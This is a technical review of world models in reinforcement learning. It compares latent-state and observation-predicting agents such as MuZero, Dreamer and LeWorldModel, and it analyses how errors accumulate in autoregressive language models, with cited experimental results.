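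In chess, shogi and Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that used the real rules in its search. On the 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free agent. But MuZero's dynamics function has no random part, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events to later work. The method also doesn't directly cover games with hidden cards, such as poker or whist.

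*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains why such a model can plan well even if its states don't resemble the world. The paper treats the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as an update in which any function that gives each state a number can replace V.

Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if the Bellman update gives the same result under both models for every state, policy and function in the set. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will get the same results with either model.

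Suppose a delivery robot opens a door to a room where the curtains are open half the time. The curtains change much of the camera image but don't affect deliveries, so the room is worth 10 either way. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the true update is 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 10) = 9. A model that merges the two states and always predicts closed curtains also gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the merger is safe for deliveries. If the robot is later given the job of closing curtains, a room with open curtains might be worth only 4. The true update is then 0.9 × (½ × 4 + ½ × 10) = 6.3, but the merged model still gives 9.

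The definition also allows a model to replace a gamble that leads with equal odds to states worth 0 and 10 with a guaranteed step to a state worth 5. A deterministic model can therefore give correct values in a world that involves chance, but it can give wrong ones when the agent needs to react to the outcome. In the earlier two-step example, an agent that goes up and sees where it has landed can always collect 30. A deterministic model represents both possible places as a single state, where either move earns 15 on average, so a search that uses the model can undervalue going up.

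Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as one adds policies and functions for which the model must be accurate, so the model can leave out less. With 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. A single value function imposes at most 400 equations on them, while 100 linearly independent functions, checked for every action, leave only the true model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents the freedom to ignore task-irrelevant details as the benefit of value equivalence. An agent that must handle many unforeseen tasks gets less of that benefit.

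Value equivalence is the clearest theoretical support for premise 2, that predicting observations wastes capacity. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model cannot represent the world exactly, fitting its transitions as closely as possible to the data may produce wrong values even when the same model could have produced correct ones. But the proof concerns transitions between states, not images, so the objection also applies to latent-state models trained without regard to reward. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that models that predict future latent states still spend most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant.

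TD-MPC2 has no decoder, but it learns from more than reward and value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this family of algorithms as also having a loss for latent consistency, which means that a predicted latent state should match the one the encoder later produces. The agent plans by improving short sequences of actions in latent space. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested it on 104 continuous control tasks with the same settings and found that it clearly outperformed existing methods. They also trained a single agent with 317 million parameters to perform 80 tasks involving different bodies and sets of actions.

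### Predicting the next latent state

Many recordings of robots contain images and actions but no rewards. Joint-embedding models can learn from such data without rebuilding the images, because the target for each prediction is the encoder's own vector for the next frame. The simplest loss is the squared distance between the two:

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², where zₜ = enc(oₜ) and ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

By itself, this loss leads to collapse, because the encoder can bring it to zero by producing the same vector for every observation. Even without complete collapse, the encoder can reduce the loss by shrinking its vectors, without the model learning anything. If every vector becomes a tenth as long, the loss falls to a hundredth of its value. Zhu adds that an encoder may keep features that are easy to predict and discard those that matter for control.

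Reconstruction prevents collapse because a decoder cannot rebuild an image from a code that contains no information about it. Predicting reward and value helps for a similar reason, wherever they vary between states. Joint-embedding models need another way to prevent collapse. DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder, pretrained on a large collection of images, which cannot collapse. Other models take their targets from a slowly changing average of the encoder's past versions and do not let training adjust those targets directly. PLDM adds loss terms that keep the vectors varied, which gives it a loss with seven terms whose weights someone has to tune.

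*LeWorldModel*, by Lucas Maes, Quentin Le Lidec, LeCun and others, needs only two terms:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

SIGReg compares a batch of latent vectors, Z, with a standard bell-shaped distribution in all dimensions. This is hard to test directly in 192 dimensions, so the method draws 1,024 random directions and measures how far each vector extends along each of them. This gives a list of numbers for every direction, and a statistical test scores how far each list departs from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. SIGReg is the average of these scores. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved that a distribution matching the target along every direction also matches it as a whole, which justifies the shortcut. Collapsed vectors would give the same number repeatedly, and shrunken ones would give too narrow a curve, so SIGReg penalises both. In practice, only the weight λ, normally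 0.1, needs tuning. The term ensures that the vectors vary but does not determine what information that variation encodes.

The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. An encoder with about 5 million parameters turns each frame into a vector of 192 numbers. A transformer with the other 10 million predicts the next vector from up to three recent vectors and the actions. The model learns from 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes per task, without rewards.

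To act, the agent receives a picture of the goal and encodes it as z_g. It then uses the cross-entropy method to look for actions that bring the last predicted state, ẑ_H, as close as possible to the goal:

cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

In each round, the planner tries 300 action sequences and keeps the best 30. It runs 30 rounds on Push-T and 10 on the other tasks. A plan covers five predicted steps of five actions each, and the agent carries out all 25 actions before it plans again.

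Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, tabulate the success rates of LeWorldModel and its two closest rivals:

| Task | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block into position | 96% | 78% | 74% |
| Reacher: bring a two-jointed arm into a given pose | 86% | 78% | 79% |
| Two-Room: go through a door to a point in the next room | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| OGBench-Cube: pick up a cube and put it in its place | 74% | 65% | 86% |

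LeWorldModel won on Push-T and Reacher. On Push-T it even beat a version of DINO-WM that also received readings of the agent's own position and movement. But it lost on Two-Room, the simplest task. The paper suggests that a dot moving on a plane varies in too few ways to fill a 192-dimensional bell curve. Yet a probe could read the dot's position from LeWorldModel's vectors as accurately as from PLDM's, so the vectors contained the state. The paper therefore suggests that the fault lies in the predicted dynamics or in the planning. Distances between vectors may be part of the problem, because two points on either side of a wall may have similar vectors even if the route between them is long.

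The paper attributes LeWorldModel's weaker result on the cube task to the greater visual complexity of a three-dimensional scene. DINO-WM's encoder had the advantage of earlier training on about 124 million images. Probes recovered the position of the robot's gripper almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's vectors, but hardly anything about its rotation, which they recovered well from DINO-WM's vectors.

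LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM because it represents a frame with one vector, while DINO-WM uses about 200. The LeWorldModel paper reports that a full plan takes under one second. Gao and Xu report 33.7 seconds for LeWorldModel's search, so the two papers probably timed different amounts of work. The tasks were short, as the goal image typically came from 25 time steps after the starting point in the same recording. The LeWorldModel paper lists short planning horizons as a limitation.

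### Predicting frames as tokens

IRIS, which Vincent Micheli, Eloi Alonso and François Fleuret introduced in 2022, treats an Atari game much as a language model treats text. One network learns to compress each frame into a short string of tokens and to rebuild the frame from them. A transformer then reads the tokens and actions so far and predicts the tokens of the next frame one by one, along with the reward and whether the game ends. A policy learns by acting in the resulting rollouts.

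IRIS's world model predicts the next token in a sequence that includes actions, and its predictions were good enough for the agent to learn from. IRIS is one of several agents built for a benchmark of 26 Atari games that allows only about two hours of play in each. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 scored higher on this benchmark, but the two agents differ in so many ways that the result is weak evidence against using tokens.

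Dreamer 4 (2025), by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, moves the Dreamer line towards the same design. It replaces the recurrent network with a transformer that predicts compressed versions of future frames, and the agent still learns its behaviour in rollouts. In its survey of earlier work, *LeWorldModel* lists Dreamer 4 both among models that generate future observations and among those that train a policy on latent dynamics. Both descriptions fit, because a compressed frame is a latent code that a decoder can turn back into a picture.

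### Planning before each action, or practising beforehand

PlaNet, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel plan at decision time. Dreamer and IRIS train a policy on trajectories simulated by their models, then act using only that policy. MuZero plans by searching before each move, and also trains its policy on the search results.

Planning takes a lot of computation for every action, but it lets the agent change goals without retraining. With LeWorldModel, an agent can pursue a new goal when given an image of it. A trained policy needs only one pass through the network per action, which suits a fast-moving robot, but it is tied to the rewards it was trained on. Policy training also works with more kinds of model. Zhu points out that standard reinforcement learning methods can use simulated experience regardless of how the simulator represents it internally, whether as frames, tokens or latent vectors.

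When Dreamer acts, it still runs its encoder and memory, because the actor takes the latent state as input, but it does not run the dynamics predictor. It acts as a recurrent policy, mapping a history to an action without comparing the consequences of different actions. This matters for premise 5, that planning needs an explicit model to query. DreamerV3 needed a world model to learn how to find diamonds, but it did not use the model to predict future states while finding them.

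Like LeCun's proposed planner, nearly all of these agents are autoregressive in their rollouts. Dreamer's dynamics loss closely resembles next-token prediction. With q held fixed, reducing KL[q ‖ p] means giving higher probability to the codes that the encoder produces, and these codes are sets of discrete symbols that the network predicts from earlier symbols and actions. The main difference from a language model is that Dreamer also learns what its symbols stand for during training, and can favour symbols that are easier to predict. Gao and Xu's Fast LeWorldModel is an exception to autoregressive rollouts. Given the present latent state and the first k actions of a plan, it predicts the state after those k actions in one step, and does so for every k in parallel. In their tests, average success rose from 85.8% to 90.5%.

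Several of the best-known model-based reinforcement learning agents predict or reconstruct observations, and MuZero depends on reward. Their results in Minecraft, Go and Atari are therefore not evidence for LeCun's version of latent-state modelling, which avoids generative models and keeps reinforcement learning to a minimum. LeWorldModel follows his advice most closely, and its successes so far are on small simulated tasks.

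## Does predicting every detail harm control?

Premise 2, that predicting observations wastes capacity on irrelevant detail, holds for some agents. Agents that reconstruct every pixel often fail when researchers play a video behind the robot. But predicting latent states does not reliably solve the problem. In several experiments, the more accurate model produced worse plans, whether it predicted pixels or latent states.

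### A ball in front of a tree

Suppose a robot has to catch a ball using a camera that produces grey frames of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. Fluttering leaves fill 4,000 pixels, each with a brightness variance of 0.01. The ball covers 9 pixels and differs from its background by 0.5. A model that predicts neither the flutter nor the ball has an expected squared error of 4,000 × 0.01 = 40 from the leaves and 9 × 0.5² = 2.25 from the ball. The leaves account for about 95% of the loss, even though the robot doesn't need to predict them to catch the ball.

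A large loss does not by itself take up a network's capacity. If the leaves' flutter is completely random, nothing the network learns can reduce the loss of 40, and only the ball is left to learn. Partly predictable detail causes the trouble. If the wind makes half the leaves' variance predictable, forecasting them can reduce the loss by up to 20, about nine times as much as tracking the ball. A network too small to learn both will tend to learn the leaves.

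Reconstruction is more exposed to this problem than forecasting. Dreamer's encoder receives the frame that its decoder has to rebuild, so the code can record even random flutter and save most of the 40. A model that forecasts the next frame from earlier ones, as a language model forecasts tokens, can't do this because it doesn't receive the next frame as input. Most experiments with distracting backgrounds used agents that reconstruct frames, so they are weaker evidence about autoregressive prediction.

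Latent prediction encourages the encoder to leave out random detail, such as the fluttering of leaves, because including it makes the latent state harder to predict. But detail can be predictable and still irrelevant to control. If leaves sway regularly in the wind, encoding their motion adds variation that is easy to predict, which helps keep the prediction loss low and satisfy any term that penalises collapse.

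### Films behind the robot

PlaNet and Dreamer became known for their results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots in front of plain backgrounds. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) points out that everything that changes in these images is relevant to the task, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent ignores irrelevant changes. Researchers therefore add distractions, usually by replacing the background with real video.

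*Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that PlaNet failed completely when the background behind a running cheetah kept changing, while a method without reconstruction coped better. Pictures decoded from the agents' latent states help explain such failures. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), Dreamer reproduced the irrelevant video but missed the robot's outline, and in another environment it mistook a distracting object for the target. *MuDreamer* found that DreamerV3, when tested with background videos of driving cars, kept the details of the background and lost the robot's body. The MuDreamer agent, which learns without reconstruction, kept the body and blurred the background.

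One remedy is to keep predicting pixels but weight them by relevance. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) found that an agent trained to reconstruct images with distractors could fail to learn anything, but argued that reconstructing only the relevant parts of an image works well. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) applies this idea to DreamerV3. *Segment to Focus* (2026) shows the effect of restricting the loss in models that infer actions from video. With a loss over the whole frame, the model reproduced the distracting film, the camera shake and even random changes to the robot's colour. Restricting the loss to a mask around the robot made the model reproduce the robot sharply and blur the rest. The problem was therefore how the loss weighted the pixels. However, supplying the mask requires knowing in advance what matters.

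Removing the decoder is not enough to make an agent robust to visual distractions. In *Contrastive World Models*, Li (2026) compared Dreamer with two agents that don't reconstruct observations. One predicts latent states, with targets from a slowly changing average of its encoder. The other uses a contrastive loss, which trains latent states to share as much information as possible with features of future observations. All three did about equally well on plain scenes, but the contrastive agent did much better than the other two with distractors or video backgrounds.

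A video background that plays smoothly is particularly challenging for contrastive methods that look for what stays consistent over time, because the video is consistent too. *StarWM* (2026) uses this kind of background and another that jumps to a random frame at every step. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) makes the background depend on the agent's own movements. This background is complex and predictable but useless for the task, and it sometimes replaced the agent in DreamerV3's reconstructions.

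*CF-JEPA* (2026) tries to make joint-embedding models robust by splitting the latent state into a part that the agent's actions can influence and a part that they cannot, and planning with only the first. This should exclude a film or a tree from planning, but it is less clear that it would exclude the shadow, because the agent's actions influence it.

Reconstruction has often worked better when the scene contains few irrelevant details. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) reports that in Crafter, a small survival game, earlier agents without reconstruction did worse than agents with it. The paper's own latent-prediction agent matched Dreamer but did not beat it. Reconstruction can also help when rewards are rare, because it prevents collapse while the agent is still exploring. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that adding a latent-prediction loss to an agent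 without a planner was crucial in some environments and harmful in others.

### How large should the latent state be?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, provide a theory of what a model gains by predicting a smaller vector. For each action, they consider a table with a row for every observation before the action and a column for every observation after it. Each entry is the probability of that pair, rescaled by how common the two observations are. They show that training a joint-embedding model, with one extra term in the loss, amounts to approximating the table by one of rank k, where k is the number of dimensions in the latent state. The rank limits how many independent patterns the approximation can contain. The best approximation leaves an error of

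σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …

where the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure the strength of the table's patterns. If they are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, two dimensions leave an error of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, and three leave 0.01.

The theory then bounds the planner's regret, which here means the difference between the best possible chance of reaching the goal and the planner's own chance. For a plan of T steps, and apart from some further constants,

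regret ≤ 2cT √( approximation error + sample error )

where c depends on how unevenly common the observations are. The approximation error is the sum above, and it falls as k grows. The sample error comes from fitting the model to limited data, and it typically rises with k. Cui and colleagues treat observation prediction as the limiting case, in which the encoder changes nothing and k is as large as it can be. The approximation error is then zero and the sample error is at its greatest. A smaller latent state is better if it can hold what the task needs without much else.

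This account fits the random leaves well. If each pattern of leaves is equally likely to follow any other, the leaves add no new singular values to the table, so a small latent state can omit them without loss. A looping film is different because each frame has its own successor, which multiplies the number of patterns by the number of frames. The best approximation keeps the strongest patterns whether or not a task depends on them, so in this theory too, latent prediction filters out unpredictable detail but can keep predictable detail that is irrelevant to the task.

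The theorem for plans of several steps assumes deterministic transitions, meaning that each pair of observation and action leads to exactly one next observation. Cui and colleagues defend this as true of real dynamic systems. But the assumption is a serious weakness because it excludes unpredictable noise, and the advantage they claim for latent prediction concerns such noise.

Assuming determinism also makes the bound uninformative for small latent states. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common images, and an action leads from each image to a different next image. The table then has a single 1 in every row and column, so all 1,000 singular values are 1. A latent state with 192 dimensions leaves an approximation error of 808. For a five-step plan with c = 1, the bound on regret is at least 2 × 5 × √808, or about 284. Regret is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed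 1. The theorem for single-step plans does not assume determinism.

An experiment by Cui and colleagues gives more direct support. They simulated a point that moves on a plane when the agent accelerates it. Two models received features of the point's position and velocity, further features computed from those, and unrelated random numbers. Both had the same encoder and recurrent predictor, but one learned to predict the latent state three steps ahead, and the other learned to predict the observation at that step through a decoder. With each model, the agent planned using the cross-entropy method and replanned after every action. The models did about equally well on short, easy tasks. As the noise level and the number of steps needed to reach the goal increased, the latent model's performance declined less, and the gap was widest at 25 steps.

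The "noise level" in this experiment is the weight of the random numbers in the reconstruction loss. The latent model has no such loss, so raising the noise level makes training harder only for the reconstruction model. The result confirms that weighting noise heavily in the loss produces a worse planner, but a fairer test would add noise to the observations of both models. The two planners also measured distance to the goal differently, one between latent states and the other between observations, so the difference in success may not come entirely from training.

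Another experiment in the paper illustrates the opposite danger, that a latent state can leave out useful information. DINO-WM normally plans with the vectors from the last layer of its frozen encoder. On the Push-T block-pushing task, adding vectors from a middle layer raised success from 64.0% to 74.7% at a horizon of 25 steps, and from 6.7% to 14.0% at 75 steps. Including the last layer twice, which made the latent state just as large without adding information, gave 68.0% and 8.0%.

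### When the details matter

Small details can decide what an agent should do. DIAMOND, introduced by Eloi Alonso and colleagues in *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), learns Atari games inside a world model that generates each frame by gradually removing noise from a random image. Its frames are more detailed and consistent than the ones IRIS rebuilds from tokens. In IRIS's rollouts of the game Asterix, an enemy could turn into a reward and back. A policy trained in such rollouts gets misleading feedback about which objects to touch. On the benchmark of 26 games, with random play scored as 0 and a human tester as 1, DIAMOND averaged 1.46, compared with 1.05 for IRIS and 1.10 for DreamerV3. Atari screens contain few distractions, so this result does not conflict with the experiments on video backgrounds.

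*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of model on simulated control tasks with the same planner. LeWorldModel, the Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict latent states, while DriftWorld generates pixels. The Sensorimotor World Model also learns to infer which action led from one latent state to the next, which encourages it to keep information about whatever the agent can control. The last column covers three models that received the simulator's true state instead of images.

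| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | DriftWorld (pixels) | Models given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 89.3% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 99.3–100% |
| Push-T | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 43.3% | 89.3–92.7% |
| Insert-Peg | 26.7% | 70.0% | 35.3% | 63.3% | 71.3–74.0% |
| Cube | 30.7% | 72.7% | 60.0% | 30.7% | 20.7–30.0% |

DriftWorld did much worse than the latent models on Push-T but beat two of the three on Insert-Peg. A fifth image-based model, IRASim, which generates compressed video frames, did worse than all of them on every task. The differences among the latent models are as striking as any between latent and pixel prediction. On Cube, LeWorldModel scored less than half as much as the Sensorimotor World Model, even though the two share the same encoder and predictor architecture. Success on this task required the gripper to have the right rotation,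 and probes in the LeWorldModel paper showed hardly any trace of rotation in the model's vectors, which may partly explain its low score.

### Better predictions, worse plans

The models that received the true state did best on Push-T and Insert-Peg but poorly on Cube. Nam and colleagues warn against concluding that learned latent states are generally superior, because the models differed in more than their inputs. They suggest that a state can contain all the right facts in a form that doesn't suit the planner. The test's design supports this, because the planner minimised the distance to the goal over all 15 numbers describing the state. Seven of them gave the cube's orientation and the gripper's opening, contact and velocity, none of which counted towards success. An exact description of the state can therefore give weight to irrelevant details, as a pixel loss does.

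Nathan Lambert and colleagues named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The model is trained to predict recorded transitions accurately on average, but the agent needs a model that leads to good actions. The researchers altered a good model of a pole balanced on a cart until it controlled the cart much worse, even though it predicted recorded data about as accurately as before.

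You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove what a planner does need. Let D(u) be the true distance from the goal after plan u, and D̂(u) the predicted distance. The planner picks the plan û with the smallest predicted distance, while u* is the plan that is really best. Then

D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2 × the largest value of |D̂(u) − D(u)|

over all the plans considered. The factor of 2 arises because the chosen plan can be worse than it looks, and the best plan can look worse than it is, each by at most the largest error. Nothing in the proof depends on the latent state, so it applies equally to a planner that predicts frames.

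Suppose plan A would end 2 cm from the goal and the model predicts 2.5 cm, while plan B would end 6 cm away and the model predicts 2.4 cm. The planner chooses B and ends up 4 cm further from the goal than it would have with A. If the model had predicted 60 cm for B, a much larger error, the planner would have chosen A. Errors are dangerous when they make a bad plan look good, and a planner that searches through hundreds of plans is likely to find such errors. Average prediction error is a poor guide to them because it is measured on recorded situations, and candidate plans often lead to situations outside the recordings.

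In experiments with joint-embedding models on Two-Room and Push-T, You and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (0.024) between prediction loss on held-out recordings and success at the task. Success correlated more strongly (0.62) with prediction accuracy in the situations that the planner's candidate actions led to. Three Push-T models with similar prediction losses succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of trials. The samples were small, with three training runs per condition.

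They also added a loss that trained the model to predict the next low-dimensional observation from its predicted latent state, using a linear map. This raised the success rate by 7.8 percentage points on Cube and by 1.2 on Reacher, where there was less room for improvement. Predicting an observation can therefore help a latent model, at least when the observation is compact and relevant.

AnyGoal contains a similar case, in which planning got worse even though prediction error fell. Nam and colleagues took models trained on Two-Room and tested them on new routes through the same rooms. DriftWorld's prediction error on these routes was about a hundredth of its error on the original ones, but its success rate fell from 90.0% to 73.3%. LeWorldModel's error over 25 steps also fell slightly, while its success rate dropped from 89.3% to 80.7%.

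The strongest evidence against latent prediction as a training target comes from Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*. Their agent learns from recordings without rewards and then has to reach new goals. They train its world model so that the value calculated from an imagined latent state matches the progress in the recording. If the goal lies d steps ahead, the target is

−(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is −9.6 for a state 10 steps from the goal and −39.5 for one 50 steps away. Under the principle of value equivalence, the imagined latent state does not have to resemble the one the encoder would compute from the real next observation.

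Hu and Xu then trained the imagined states to match the encoder's states instead, and left the other settings unchanged. Across four datasets, the error in predicting the next latent state fell by one to eight orders of magnitude, but the success rate did not improve on any of them. It fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on a dataset of varied object manipulation, and from 79.2% to 0% on one where a robot moves a cube and the agent sees only images.

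In the cube task, the encoder collapsed. Collapse cannot explain the other failure, because the agent in that task received the true state and its encoder passed that state on unchanged. Hu and Xu also tried latent prediction on image-based tasks with SIGReg, the term LeWorldModel uses to prevent collapse. Adding SIGReg helped but did not close the gap.

Hu and Xu report that LeWorldModel, PLDM and TD-MPC2 scored zero on 12 of 13 image datasets, but the search method may partly explain these scores. The VPFlow agent considers only actions that resemble those in the recordings. When Hu and Xu used the cross-entropy method to search freely among all actions with VPFlow's own model, average success over 30 datasets was 10.0%, compared with 28.0% without any search and 52.1% with the restricted search. A free search seems to find plans that the model wrongly rates as good.

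This evidence supports the part of premise 2 that says a planner can do without most details. But it counts against LeCun's remedy, because latent prediction without reward or value provides no way to identify which details are unnecessary. It also doesn't support predicting pixels, since Hu and Xu did not test a pixel-predicting model.

### What carries over to text

The premise is weaker for text because people choose what to write down. A person describing the robot's view would mention the ball but probably not the movement of each leaf. A sentence such as "the ball is rolling left" is close to a compact state. Writers also omit facts that a planner might need, but a latent-state model trained on the same text would lack them too.

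Text still contains detail that no decision depends on. If a writer is equally likely to choose "big" or "large", the choice adds one bit to the loss, as much as an even chance between "the test passed" and "the test failed". Software agents also read a lot of text that nobody selected, such as program logs. A random identifier of 40 hexadecimal characters in a log adds 160 bits, 160 times as much as the test result. But as with completely random leaves, a model can't learn to predict the identifier when it first appears, so the identifier raises the average loss without drawing capacity away from the test result. Developers can also leave such tokens out of the loss, much as a mask removes the background from a video.

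Partly predictable details, such as an author's spelling habits or the layout of a licence notice, could take up a network's capacity, as wind-blown leaves do. Whether this matters depends on the network's size and how much it gains from learning such details. Teoh and colleagues got a small gain on ordinary language by adding a latent loss, which is little evidence of a large waste of capacity. However, they kept the next-token loss, so their results don't show what a model would gain by dropping it.

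## Do errors grow faster when a model predicts observations?

Errors accumulate over long sequences whether a model predicts observations or latent states. In both cases, how long a system remains reliable depends heavily on whether it can detect and correct its errors. Premise 3 requires errors to grow faster when a model predicts observations, and there is little evidence that they do.

### When one mistake ruins everything

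LeCun's prediction that autoregressive language models are doomed is based on the formula (1 − e)ⁿ, or pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting a single step right. Alaswad and colleagues use the same formula to explain why language models become incoherent on long tasks.

The same formula also supports a more hopeful conclusion, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Solving pⁿ = s for n gives the number of steps that a model can complete with success rate s:

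n = ln s / ln p

A model with a success rate of one half can do tasks of 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up in a test of single steps, therefore lets the model do tasks ten times as long. So even if the formula is right, it sets a fixed limit on task length only if the error rate stops falling.

The formula also assumes that the model never corrects itself, and allowing for correction gives a very different result. Suppose that at each step, a model has a 1% chance of going wrong if it is on course and a 20% chance of recovering if it is off course. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so if x is the share of time spent off course, then 0.01 × (1 − x) = 0.2 × x, which gives x ≈ 0.048, or about 5%.

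| Steps | On course at the end, no recovery | Average steps off course, no recovery | On course at the end, 20% recovery | Average steps off course, 20% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 96% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 95% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 901 | 95% | 47 |

Some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one slip in a hundred is of this kind, the model makes an irreparable mistake about once in 10,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding one still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but at this much lower rate. The chance is about 91% over 1,000 steps and about 39% over 10,000. The rate of irreparable mistakes depends on the task as well as the model.

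### Copying an expert

Imitation learning researchers have studied the same problem for decades. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a policy on records of an expert at work to predict the expert's next action. Next-token training is behaviour cloning in which the actions are tokens and the experts are the people who wrote the text.

A cloned policy can fail in a way that its training error does not reveal. Imagine a car that learns from the records of a driver who always stays on the road. If it drifts onto the verge, it is in a situation that the records never show, so it may not know how to get back. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate the classic bound that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. If the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets, and each of the H steps is worth up to one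 point, the policy's expected loss compared with the expert is at most of the order of

ε H²

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to slip, and the other from the number of points the model can still lose after a slip. The columns without recovery show this growth while errors are still rare. The average number of steps off course rises almost fourfold, from 0.5 after 10 steps to 2.0 after 20. Ross and Bagnell also found a three-state environment in which the loss grows this fast.

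One remedy is DAgger, a 2011 algorithm that repeatedly lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Its bound replaces one factor of H with μ, the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When μ is small because mistakes are easy to undo, the loss grows only in proportion to H, as it does in the columns with recovery.

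Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning itself can do better than researchers had thought. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one used for next-token prediction, and assume that the model is able to represent the expert's policy. With up to one point per step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy then depends on the expert and the learner:

- It grows in proportion to H if the expert is deterministic and the learner applies the same rule at every step.
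- It can grow with H² if the learner has a separate rule for each step.
- It can also grow with H² if the expert acts partly at random, unless mistakes are cheap to undo.

If the total reward is capped, for example at one point for finishing the task, a deterministic expert and a shared rule remove the dependence on H. These results don't contradict Ross and Bagnell's bound, which limits the damage from a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues study how well a policy trained on a given number of demonstrations will do, and their proof compares whole trajectories rather than adding up errors at single steps.

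In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did not fall further short as episodes got longer. It is less certain that this holds for language models. Although a transformer applies the same weights at every position, the best guarantee does not cover language models, because people who write text choose partly at random among many good continuations. In small experiments on text generation, Foster and colleagues found that performance was largely independent of length, but the results were less clear-cut than for the robot and the game.

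The bounds concern policies that learn from records of an expert's behaviour. Such a policy can drift off the expert's path whether its input is latent states or camera frames, so the theory gives no reason to expect errors to grow faster when a model predicts observations.

### How long language models stay on course

Sinha and colleagues measured error growth directly by giving language models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no errors in 15 turns. If its error rate had stayed at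 1% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The error rate therefore rose as the task went on, which is worse than the constant rate the exponential formula assumes. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors they made, and making the models larger did not help. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from the training objective, because a model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

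Self-conditioning is the best evidence for premise 3, because it traces growing errors to predicting what comes next in a record. But it disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training on reward may have favoured correct answers over likely continuations. It may also have helped that the models reasoned about each turn without referring to their earlier answers, since removing old turns from the context improved the other models too. The test showed that earlier errors didn't lead to more errors, but not that the models could repair them, because it scored each update separately and didn't ask them to correct a wrong total.

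Reasoning also let models finish longer tasks in a single answer. Without it, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 with 80% success, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could add up 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and the test is easier than a task in which each step depends on the last, because numbers can be added in any order.

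*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tackles the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When language models of the time had to write out the whole solution, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

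Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, and called it separately for every move. Each call received a strategy for solving the puzzle, the present arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new arrangement. The system repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), an answer that wins by k votes is right with probability

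1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of a perfect solution is about 99.9%. Without voting, the chance would be 0.999 to the power of 1,048,575, or effectively zero. The system completed all the moves without an error. In theory, the required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would not need many more votes per step.

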